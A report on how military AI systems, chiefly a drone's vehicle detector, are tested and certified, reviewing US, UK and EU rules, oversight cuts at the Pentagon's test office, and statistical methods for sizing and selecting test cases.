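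The time saving is supposed to come from clearer requirements and from reusing evidence. Kapusta and colleagues argue that the safety, cybersecurity and legal offices currently each run their own review, and developers repeat tests or rewrite reports to satisfy them. Separate reviews can also miss a danger that involves more than one office's area. A safety board may approve a robot's mechanics while the security testers look only at its software, and nobody checks whether a doctored image could make it swerve.

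This could plausibly save work without losing evidence, but the paper reports no trial and no measured saving. The framework also leaves others to decide what levels of performance and risk are acceptable, and its designers say programmes need more detail before they can apply it. Tools that assemble assurance cases automatically might further reduce the clerical work, but a person would still have to judge the argument.

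### A trial on a low-criticality detector

A second 2025 proposal, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, did include a trial, on a system much like the drone's detector. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv8, a commercial object-detection network, to recognise military and civilian vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft. They called the system Air Sight and assessed it at level D of DO-178C, where a failure has only a minor effect on the aircraft.

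The Air Sight assessment set the rigour of validation by rating the system's criticality on the aviation scale, how independently it acts and how complex its model is. Air Sight rated low for criticality, moderate for autonomy and highest for complexity, so its network needed extensive validation even though a failure could not endanger the aircraft. Software checked data quality, performance and robustness, while people reviewed matters such as documentation and usability. The assessment combined the results into a weighted score out of 100.

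| Part of the assessment | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 |
| Total | 74.7 | |

On their scale, 74.7 means "moderate assurance" and anything below 60 is insufficient. Quality assurance, which covers monitoring after certification, usability and audits, would have failed on its own, but the average hides this. Air Sight could have scored zero for quality assurance and still reached 64.2, which counts as "limited assurance". An assurance case handles this better, because strength in other parts of the argument can't make up for a part that fails.

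To check their approach, Sridhar and colleagues added random noise to the validation pictures. The detector then found 75 percent of the real vehicles (its recall), and 79 percent of its detections were correct. They call the loss of performance minimal but give no noise-free figures for comparison. A detector that misses one vehicle in four would fall far short of the drone's specification. They also concluded that the system needed no recertification, because the change in its predictions stayed below their threshold of 30 percent.

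The trial showed that a small team can run much of such an assessment with ordinary tools, and it found weaknesses, including users who struggled to interpret the system's decisions in fast-changing scenes. It did not measure how long the assessment took or compare it with a manual one, and no regulator certified anything. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that Air Sight's output may influence tactical decisions. The aviation level does not cover those decisions, so a military user would need to judge separately what they could lead to.

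### American, British and European requirements

The most specific US requirements for operational testing of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. Programmes must base the scope of their tests on an assessment of risk, but the manual sets no numerical scale for it. Its requirements for data are much firmer. Developers may use three sets of examples: one to train the model, one to tune it and one to test the finished version. Operational testers must hold a fourth set that shares no examples with the others and that the developers never see. This set must represent operations and include conditions unlike those in training.

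For the drone, this means someone other than the developer must gather and label aerial pictures, perhaps including some of burnt-out trucks and snow. This costs more than reusing the developer's pictures, but it protects the second line of the assurance case above. The manual also requires the programme manager to give testers access to the training data and to list in advance the events after fielding that will trigger new tests.

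The manual focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, like the detector. It excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI (including large language models) until test procedures for them mature.

British policy covers more kinds of AI but goes into less detail. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to object detection in reconnaissance, reinforcement learning in command systems and language models used in personnel work. Developers must show that a system meets its performance targets with a level of confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure". They must test it across the whole operational design domain, including the edges, and show that it behaves safely outside that domain. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new. If uncertainty about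 the evidence is too great, they must not use AI.

One British option could reduce the burden when AI replaces an existing method that performs acceptably. The programme may argue that the new method is at least as good overall. For example, if trained observers watching the drone's raw video find 90 of every 100 vehicles, the programme could argue for a detector that finds 92, although it would first have to measure the observers' performance properly. Another provision suggests structural coverage of the model as evidence of sufficient testing, but this is less useful because neuron coverage is only weakly linked to faults found.

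How senior an approver a project needs also depends on its risk. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), projects with a critical ethical risk go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, or exceptionally to ministers, while those with a minor risk stay within the responsible military command or organisation. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention. The risk rating assumes that the planned safeguards are in place and working, so a programme that overestimates its operator's ability to catch mistakes could also be given too junior an approver.

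The European Union has no binding equivalent. Its AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency helps member states cooperate on equipment but cannot impose test requirements on them, so its 2025 white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* is advisory. Each national ministry decides what evidence to demand.

The American manual and the British directive both let whoever accepts the risk decide how many sightings are enough for the drone programme. This makes sense for rules that cover everything from logistics to missiles, but two offices can follow the same rule and ask for very different amounts of testing.

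### Whether programme offices can act on the rules

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (June 2026) examined whether the US rules for buying software give a programme office enough guidance. They took two invented programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and the other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They looked for instructions on five matters and rated each "explicit", "partial" or "absent".

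The guidance for the targeting system was rated "explicit" only on testing. It was rated "partial" on data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight. The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps relate to AI and not to the pathway in general.

The good result for testing depends on supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, because the core documents call for a test strategy but leave the advice on AI to that guidance. A programme office that overlooks it may test a model as if it were ordinary software. After fielding, the office may also treat a retrained model as a routine software update, because the core guidance doesn't specify when declining performance requires retraining or fresh approval.

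Lugo and Davis assessed documents rather than real programmes, and only one of them did the rating. Their November 2025 list of documents also omits Manual 5000.101, which calls for independent test data and for criteria, set in advance, for when to run new tests. The gap they found in management after fielding may therefore be somewhat smaller on paper. But each programme must choose its own criteria under the manual, and other policies don't supply them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not define which model updates are "substantial" enough to need revalidation.

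### Scaling evidence and dropping it

A programme scales its evidence to the risk when it can name a claim it will no longer test and explain why the intended use does not depend on that claim. If the detector only helps an analyst, the programme can skip trials of operators approving shots under pressure, because nobody approves shots. If operators will still approve shots and the programme skips the trials only to meet a deadline, it is dropping evidence that the use requires. Both decisions save the same number of test days, so the difference is visible in a written assurance case but not in a schedule.

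Scaled evidence is also valid only for the use it was scaled to. A software engineer might connect the detector's output to an artillery fire-control system in an afternoon, and the programme would then need to run every trial it had reasonably skipped. An approval should therefore name the use as well as the software version.

Existing rules allow exceptions. A British programme that cannot meet part of JSP 936 may depart from it after assessing and managing the added risk. Under the US Department of Defense manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves exceptions for programmes on the DOT&E oversight list.

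The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 added a faster way to waive requirements. It created a board that can waive those not set by statute, including test requirements. It also set a target of putting new AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than fielding imperfect models. British leaders make a similar case for speed in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They warn that Britain will lose its operational advantage unless it adopts AI faster than its adversaries, and they promise to explore ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task".

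A waiver can be a legitimate way to match the evidence required to the intended use, for instance when a rule written for missiles also applies to software that sorts spare parts. Whether the US board uses its waiver power this way depends on the reasons it requires and records. That power is broad. US law requires operational testing before major programmes go into full production, but a small drone would rarely count as a major programme, and the rule that developers must not see the final test pictures comes from a manual, not a statute.

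Manual 5000.101 does not cover most of the models subject to the 30-day target, because the new models that companies release to the public are mostly generative and the manual excludes those. A month may be plenty of time to test a model that drafts routine letters. For one that helps choose targets, testers could finish in a month only if they already had a suitable independent test set and trained operators ready, and if the new model did the same job as the old one.

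### Cuts to the independent test office

DOT&E, which the manual made responsible for exceptions, has meanwhile shrunk. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to eliminate "any non-statutory or redundant functions" and cut its civilian staff. His memorandum capped the office at 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive.

The department said an internal review had found duplicated and inessential work that slowed weapons delivery, and it expected to save more than $300 million a year. Part of this case is reasonable, since the services' own operational testers still run the trials. But the gain in speed is doubtful if the government's auditors are right that testing is not usually the cause of delays.

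Critics of the cuts, including Schmidt and Guertin, put more weight on independence. The services' testers are independent of individual programmes but belong to the service that wants the weapon. A central office can also compare programmes across services and keep the evidence for later use.

In June 2026 GAO reported to Congress on the reorganisation. DOT&E shortened its oversight list in 2025 for several reasons, not only because of the staff cuts. The auditors asked Congress to consider whether DOT&E has enough authority over its own staffing to provide the oversight that Congress expects. They also suggested considering a department-owned repository for test data, since DOT&E now relies on one managed by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. This matters for faster testing because testers can reuse old results only if somebody has kept them in usable form.

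A separate GAO review in October 2026 checked whether AI projects follow the department's own responsible-AI guidelines. The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. For four projects, respondents said that no requirement matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and for three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), from the US broadcaster NPR, reports that the projects included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage.

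Ten selected projects cannot show how common these gaps are, and a project might test its system well without citing the principles. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because evidence gathered before fielding loses value as conditions change. The department has also been short of staff in both offices where someone might notice such problems, DOT&E and the separate office that oversees responsible AI.

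In their June report, the auditors paid particular attention to programmes outside the major category. They suggested that Congress consider whether it needs explicit requirements to ensure that DOT&E oversees classified programmes and those on the "middle tier" route, which is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. Much military AI is acquired through such faster routes. A small reconnaissance drone's test plan may now get an outside review only if DOT&E chooses to put the programme on its list.

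## Calculating how many tests a performance claim needs

The responsible official has to judge how much risk a programme should accept, because statistics cannot settle that question. Once the official has chosen a maximum failure rate and a confidence level, a short calculation gives the number of tests needed.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose every test has the same probability *p* of failing, and no result affects another. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests in a row all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want this number to be small, because a system as bad as *p* is then unlikely to get through. If they accept a risk *a* of passing such a system, they need (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no larger than *a*. Taking logarithms gives

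*n* = ln(*a*) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole test. For 95 percent confidence, *a* is 0.05. To support a claim that a system fails at most 1 percent of the time, ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) comes to 298.1, so testers need 299 tests without a failure.

| Maximum failure rate claimed | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence | Flying time at 95%, with 100 sightings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
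| 5% | 59 | 90 | 1 day |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 30 days |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million | 82 years |

At 95 percent confidence, the number of tests a system must pass without a failure is about 3 divided by *p*, the maximum failure rate claimed, so claiming a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes only about half as many tests again. The 95 percent describes the test procedure, in which a system that failed 1 percent of the time would pass 299 tests in a row about once in 20 attempts. It is not the probability that this detector is good enough, which also depends on what testers knew beforehand.

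### Allowing some failures

The detector's specification lets it miss 5 vehicles in 100, so 59 sightings without a miss would support the claim. But a detector that truly finds 97 percent of vehicles would find 59 in a row only about 17 percent of the time. A test that allows no misses needs the fewest sightings to protect the buyer, but it rejects most detectors that meet the requirement.

Testers can allow one failure if they add the probability of exactly one to the probability of none:

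(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ *a*.

For a 1 percent claim this raises the number of tests from 299 to 473. Allowing two failures raises it to 628.

Testers have to choose how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose they plan 299 tests with no failures allowed, see one failure, and then extend the plan to 473 tests with one failure allowed. A system that fails 1 percent of the time now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 percent. Sequential tests let testers check results repeatedly without this increase, but only because their designers account for every check in advance.

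Testers also need to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how many further successes should restore an assessor's confidence after one failure. In one of their examples, with extremely high reliability targets, an assessor who did not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers asked for only about a thousandth of the successes needed. The drone's specification also limits misses and false boxes separately, so testers need to count each.

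### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

False boxes can appear at any time, so testers count flight hours instead of sightings, and the rule of three still applies. If the drone cues a weapon and the detector may draw at most one false box every 100 hours, testers need about 300 flight hours without one. To show directly that operators wrongly approve at most one false box every 10,000 hours, testers would need 30,000 hours without a wrong approval, or nearly three and a half years of continuous flight.

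Testing the detector and its operators separately does not avoid the long flying time, because the operators must be tested on the false boxes that this detector produces in flight. Suppose 300 hours of flying support a rate of at most one false box per 100 hours, and operators then reject 299 false boxes in a row, which supports an error rate of at most 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one wrong approval in 10,000 hours, for about a hundredth of the flying that a direct test would need. But a detector that good needs about 30,000 hours to produce 299 false boxes. If the programme uses easier ones from an older version of the detector, the operators will look more reliable than they are.

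The classic statement of this difficulty is Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

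The two NASA researchers also examined ways around the problem. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For six programs from an earlier experiment, they estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, let the versions vote, and multiply their failure rates. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment they cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

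Feasible testing may not reveal such a link. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could easily run them for 100 years without seeing a joint failure. Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. A system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. A detector that processes several pictures a second is at the other extreme.

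Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question after two decades and found the basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts had shifted to the test equipment and the oracle that judges the results. In the drone example, if the people marking pictures overlook one vehicle in 1,000 and the detector overlooks the same ones, the detector will seem perfect however many pictures the test includes. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the failure rate at which testing stops being useful is not fixed but depends on the system and the budget. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level while recognising that very high reliability is hard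 to demonstrate that way.

Programmes also rarely start with no evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Strong evidence from before the road tests cuts this to 69 million, but weak evidence raises it to 476 million, because the paper's method assumes the worst wherever evidence is missing.

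Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports more than 270 million miles up to the end of June 2026. That is close to the classical figure, but the cars drove those miles in service, after the decision to deploy them that a test would have informed. The calculation also assumes no deaths and no software changes over that distance.

### Why the mix of test cases matters

A failure rate is specific to the mix of conditions in which it was measured. Waymo's cars, for example, drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). More miles on those roads would narrow the margin of error for the failure rate there, but would provide little evidence about the failure rate on farm tracks.

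*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. The supplier has promised 90 percent accuracy in Germany. Two testers each choose 1,000 pictures.

| Test set | Cats | Dogs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 900 | 100 | 94% |
| Second tester | 100 | 900 | 86% |
| German proportions | 571 | 429 | 90.7% |

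The first tester would pass the classifier and the second would reject it, although neither made a mistake in marking or counting. Adding more pictures in the same proportions would make each tester more certain of a wrong figure.

Both could correct their results by weighting cats and dogs according to their real frequencies, but weighting makes the results less precise. Suppose the drone's testers have 1,600 sightings, 1,440 on open road and 160 beside trees, but real missions are split equally between the two. After weighting, the 160 sightings beside trees determine half the result. If the detector misses vehicles at similar rates in both settings, the weighted result is about as precise as one from 576 sightings split equally between them.

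An operational design domain lists conditions without their frequencies, so it does not supply these weights. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) call the missing probability distribution over the domain an operational profile. They argue that without one, testers can cover every listed condition and still have no estimate of the remaining risk. Counting the faults found doesn't help much either. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so a team could fix many of them and barely change the failure rate.

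### Putting probabilities on the operating domain

Wiesbrock's method for building such a profile starts with a structured list of what can appear in the domain, with each property divided into classes. For the drone, the properties might include light, height, road surface, vehicle type and tree cover. Every picture belongs to exactly one combination of classes, and each combination needs a probability. Six properties with five classes each already give 15,625 combinations, which is too many probabilities to fill in by hand.

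The modeller therefore enters only how common each class is on its own and simple rules for how properties depend on each other. In Wiesbrock's railway example, snow goes with cold weather, and high-speed lines tend to have longer and straighter sections than urban ones. An algorithm then calculates a probability for each combination, keeping the individual frequencies and following the rules as closely as those frequencies permit. Testers draw combinations at random from this model, pick exact values within each class, and film or simulate each scene.

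Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on every case in a class. Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that a rough model is still better than none.

Because the cases now come from a known distribution, testers can calculate when to stop. They set the highest acceptable failure rate *p*₀ and the rate *p* that they expect. They also set two risks: *α*, of rejecting a system that performs as expected, and *β*, of accepting one that fails at rate *p*₀. The number of tests is then at least

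[*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]² / (*p* − *p*₀)²,

where *z* comes from the normal distribution and is 1.645 for a 5 percent risk and 0.842 for a 20 percent risk.

For the detector, *p*₀ is 0.05. If the developers expect it to miss 3 percent of vehicles, and the programme accepts a 5 percent risk of passing a bad detector and a 20 percent risk of failing a good one, the testers need about 630 sightings. If the detector misses 3.5 percent, they need about 1,170. Lowering the miss rate from 3.5 to 3 percent therefore nearly halves the testing needed, so a programme with few flying days may do better to improve the detector first.

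Wiesbrock did an exploratory trial of the approach in a railway research project, using it to generate cases for simulators. Its weak point is the frequencies it relies on. Rail institutes may know how many lines are urban, but several distributions in his example are uniform because he had nothing better. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper lists estimating the profile, and updating it as it changes, among the unsolved problems.

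### Related cases count for less

All the calculations so far require test cases to be independent, but frames from the same flight are not. They show the same trucks in the same light, so a detector that misses a truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that such clusters of failures occur when inputs drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while.

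Suppose a flight supplies *m* frames, each result has variance *v*, and any two results from the flight have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their sum contains *m* terms of size *v* and *m*(*m* − 1) terms of size *ρv*. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the flight's average:

(*v* / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

If the frames were independent, it would be *v* / *m*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of frames by it gives the effective sample size. For 3,000 frames from 30 flights, *m* is 100. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and the effective sample size is about 275.

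At face value, 3,000 frames without a miss would support a claim of 0.1 percent. An effective sample of 275 supports roughly 1.1 percent.

| Flights | Frames per flight | Frames to mark | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 275 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 297 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 769 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,579 |

Marking ten times as many frames from the same 30 flights adds almost nothing, because the effective sample can't exceed 300, the number of flights divided by the correlation.

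Even a slight correlation between sightings can change whether a detector passes. The detector passed the 16-day test described earlier with an interval starting at 95.5 percent, but that calculation assumed the 1,600 sightings were independent. If sightings on the same day have a correlation of only 0.02, the effective sample falls to about 537. The interval then runs from about 94.6 to 97.8 percent, and the testers can no longer rule out that the detector falls short.

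Testers can estimate the correlation by comparing how much results vary between flights and within them, but only if there are some failures. After a perfect run, they have to take the figure from earlier tests or assume one. Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when an assessor is unsure whether test results are independent. In their example, assuming independence gave the most optimistic result. If the assessor had any doubt, confidence rose at first as the run without failures grew longer, then fell, because a very long perfect run could also mean that the system had stayed in easy conditions. Testers who want stronger evidence should therefore change the place, weather and vehicles between flights rather than make each flight longer.

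### When an adversary chooses the conditions

An enemy who discovers what a detector misses will do more of it, so a test set that perfectly matches last year's exercise can overstate how well the detector will perform. Suppose the detector must find 95 percent of vehicles, and it finds 97 percent of uncovered ones but only 80 percent of those under camouflage nets. If 5 percent of vehicles in the test set have nets, it finds about 96 percent overall and passes. Once more than about 12 percent of vehicles have nets, it falls below 95 percent, and an enemy with enough nets can push it down to 80 percent.

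Programmes can deal with part of the problem by requiring the system to meet the target separately in each condition that the enemy controls. Wiesbrock proposes the same kind of rule for fairness. In his example, a railway system may miss at most one person in 100 million. It could meet that limit on average while missing people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate, if it hardly ever missed people with light skin. He therefore tests each group separately and leaves all other conditions in their natural proportions. Tests of the drone could likewise keep weather and terrain in their natural proportions, but the drone would have to meet the 95 percent requirement separately for nets, tree cover and movement at dusk.

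Testing a claim separately in each condition requires many more sightings. If a detector truly finds 97 percent of vehicles in each of four conditions, 630 sightings per condition give it an 80 percent chance of passing each test but only a 41 percent chance of passing all four. To raise that to 80 percent, testers need about 1,000 sightings per condition, or about 4,000 in total, compared with 630 for a single condition.

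Separate targets still cover only the countermeasures on the list. Tests with known nets, however many, cannot establish the detector's failure rate against a net that the enemy has not yet made. Programmes should want an opposing force to look for new weaknesses during trials, but if it finds none in a fortnight, that result depends as much on the team's skill as on the detector's quality. The approval should therefore name the countermeasures tested, and a new countermeasure should trigger further tests.

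### The baseline for a claimed saving

A programme must measure any saving against these numbers, counting effective, representative cases rather than files. Suppose two teams each cut the 3,000 frames to 600, and the correlation within a flight stays at 0.1. One team keeps 20 frames from each of the 30 flights, which reduces its effective sample from 275 to about 207. The other marks 10 frames from each of 60 flights, which gives an effective sample of about 316. Both have cut the marking by four-fifths, but the second team has paid for twice as many flights. If neither team sees a miss, only the second has the 299 effective cases needed to claim a miss rate of at most 1 percent.

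## Selecting test cases so that fewer are needed

Testers need representative cases to estimate how often the detector fails, and difficult ones to find faults. Each method below reduces the work for at least one of these purposes, but its results can mislead testers who use them for the other purpose.

| Method | How it selects tests | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial testing | Puts every pair of conditions into at least one test | No fault appeared in any pair tried |
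| Sequential testing | Continues until the results clearly favour one of two failure rates | A pass with known risks of error |
| Importance sampling | Draws likely failures more often, then weights the results | An estimated failure rate |
| Adaptive stress testing | Searches a simulator for the likeliest failure | This search found no failure |
| Test prioritisation | Ranks unmarked inputs by how unsure the network is | The inputs ranked highest contained no failure |

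### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose the programme describes the drone's surroundings with ten factors, such as light, road surface and vehicle type, each with three levels. That gives 59,049 combinations. Combinatorial testing assumes that most faults appear when only a few particular conditions are present, whatever the other factors are, so one test can check many pairs of conditions at once.

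With only four factors there are 81 combinations, and nine tests cover all the pairs.

| Test | Light | Surface | Height | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noon | Asphalt | 200 m | Truck |
| 2 | Noon | Gravel | 350 m | Tank |
| 3 | Noon | Mud | 500 m | Car |
| 4 | Low sun | Asphalt | 350 m | Car |
| 5 | Low sun | Gravel | 500 m | Truck |
| 6 | Low sun | Mud | 200 m | Tank |
| 7 | Overcast | Asphalt | 500 m | Tank |
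| 8 | Overcast | Gravel | 200 m | Car |
| 9 | Overcast | Mud | 350 m | Truck |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs appears exactly once. Mathematicians call such a table an orthogonal array. Orthogonal arrays do not exist for every set of factors, according to a presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2016). Software testers therefore use covering arrays, in which each combination appears at least once. A covering array always exists and is never larger than the orthogonal array.

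Ten factors at three levels each give 405 pairs of levels to cover, and the smallest covering array for pairs does this in 14 tests (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019, *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*). Fourteen random tests would cover about 81 percent of the pairs on average, and testers would need about 51 random tests to bring the expected number of missing pairs below one.

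Covering larger combinations costs more. The tables in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) give these ranges for the smallest possible array where mathematicians did not yet know the exact size:

| What the tests cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair of conditions | 14 |
| Every set of three | 39 to 45 |
| Every set of four | 117 to 159 |
| Every full combination | 59,049 |

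Testers first list the factors, divide each into levels and mark the combinations that cannot occur, such as snow in a heatwave. A program then builds the array. When a test fails, the testers look for the pair responsible. Each test contains 45 pairs, but if the faulty pair causes a failure every time it appears, testers can rule out any pair that also appears in a passing test. A few extra tests are usually enough to identify the faulty pair among those that remain.

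The method works well for hand-written code. The autopilot with misplaced brackets passed all four of its MC/DC tests because none of them combined a working radio link with a distance of more than five kilometres. Any set of tests that covers all pairs has to include that combination, and four tests are enough to cover all pairs for three yes-or-no conditions, so the programme would have found the fault without running more tests.

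A learned component is harder to check this way because it may fail only some of the time. If the detector misses 30 percent of tanks in low sun, a test with one such tank will probably not reveal the problem. Testers would need nine such tanks for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss. Covering every pair of conditions may also not be enough. Fourteen tests can contain at most 1,680 of the 3,240 possible sets of three conditions, so they could easily omit a white van on snow in low sun.

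A covering array ignores how often conditions occur. Snow might appear in a third of the tests but on only one mission in 50, so the pass rate doesn't reflect the mix of missions a unit will fly. Even if the 14 tests were a random sample of real missions, passing all of them would show only that the failure rate is below about 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Defenders can reply that the purpose is to find faults, and that a random sample is poor at finding rare ones. A pair of conditions that occurs on one mission in 1,000 has only a 26 percent chance of appearing in 300 random tests. If that pair defeats the detector, testers need to know, especially since an enemy may be able to create it. Both the criticism and the reply are correct, so a sensible programme runs the array first, fixes the faults it finds, and then estimates the failure rate on a representative test set.

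Testers can also use the idea to check pictures they already have, by labelling each picture with its conditions and counting the pairs covered. If 1,600 sightings cover 380 of the 405 pairs, for example, testers can plan the next flights to capture the missing 25. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), written by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes research on such coverage measures for networks that classify spectrograms, which are plots of a signal's frequencies over time. The report lists this work as basic research, so it was not yet an established method for defence programmes.

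### Stopping when the evidence suffices

A test of fixed length runs to its planned end even if the answer is clear halfway through. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that stops earlier without raising the risk of a wrong conclusion.

Testers start from the same four choices as in Wiesbrock's fixed test: a good failure rate *p*, a bad one *p*₀, and the risks *α* of rejecting a good system and *β* of accepting a bad one. They then keep a running score of how much better the bad rate explains the results than the good one does. Each failure adds ln(*p*₀/*p*), and each pass adds ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*)), which is negative. They reject the system when the score reaches ln((1 − *β*)/*α*) and accept it when the score falls to ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)).

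Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 5 percent, the unacceptable rate is 10 percent, and the risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a system are both 5 percent. Each failure adds 0.693 to a running score, each pass subtracts 0.054, and testing stops when the score reaches or crosses plus or minus 2.944. A system with no failures is accepted after 55 tests, and each failure postpones acceptance by about 14 tests. A system is rejected if it fails five of the first 14 tests or ten of the first 83.

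| True failure rate | Fixed test | Sequential test, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 290 | 160 |
| 7% | 290 | 230 |
| 10% | 290 | 130 |

The drone's programme could use the same sequential approach for the 630-sighting test calculated earlier, which distinguishes a detector that misses 3 percent of vehicles from one that misses 5 percent. With the same risks of error, the test would need an average of about 390 sightings for the better detector and about 230 for the worse one. At 100 sightings a day, the average flying time would be about four days for the better detector and a little over two for the worse one, instead of more than six.

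These are averages, and an individual test can last longer than the fixed-length one. Programmes therefore usually set a maximum length, which slightly changes the risks and must be included in the calculation. Stopping early saves only what the programme can still cancel. If it has already paid for a week on the range, stopping on Thursday brings the decision sooner but saves little money. The method is better suited to marking stored pictures, because the markers can simply stop.

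The order of the tests also matters, because testers who fly over open roads first and plan to fly beside trees later could stop early and pass a detector they have never tested near trees. They should randomise the order or require a minimum number of sightings in each condition. Wald's limits also assume independent results, so testers have to score each flight as a single result or allow for the correlation between results from the same flight.

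The decision to accept or reject a system is more trustworthy than the failure rate observed when testing stops. A system that fails 5 percent of the time has about a 6 percent chance of passing its first 55 tests in a row. If it does, the testers would be right to accept it under their rules, but the observed failure rate of zero would not show that it never fails.

### Sampling likely failures more often

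Representative sampling wastes effort when a detector is already good. If it finds 97 of every 100 vehicles, people spend most of their time labelling images that it got right. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) makes this point about accurate networks in general and argues for sampling more of the wrong outputs while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased.

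Importance sampling does this by choosing some cases more often than they occur and then giving each of them less weight. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in real use and *g*(*x*) the probability with which the testers choose it. Let *y* be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimated failure rate from *n* tests is

(1/*n*) × Σ *yᵢ* *f*(*xᵢ*)/*g*(*xᵢ*).

A case that the testers choose five times as often as it occurs therefore counts for a fifth as much.

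For example, suppose the programme has 10,000 unmarked pictures from representative flights, each showing one vehicle. The detector's scores indicate low confidence on 1,000 of them. The testers don't know that it misses 20 percent of the vehicles in those pictures and 1 percent in the other 9,000, or 2.9 percent overall. They mark 200 pictures from each group and typically find 40 misses in the low-confidence group and two in the other. The plain average, 42 out of 400, gives a miss rate of 10.5 percent, which is far too high. But the low-confidence pictures make up a tenth of the collection and half the sample, so each miss there has a weight of 0.2, and each miss in the other group has a weight of 1.8. The weighted estimate is (40 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.8)/400, or 2.9 percent.

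This estimate is about as precise as one from 585 randomly chosen pictures, so the testers have saved about a third of the marking. They have also found 42 misses to study, compared with about 12 in a random sample of 400.

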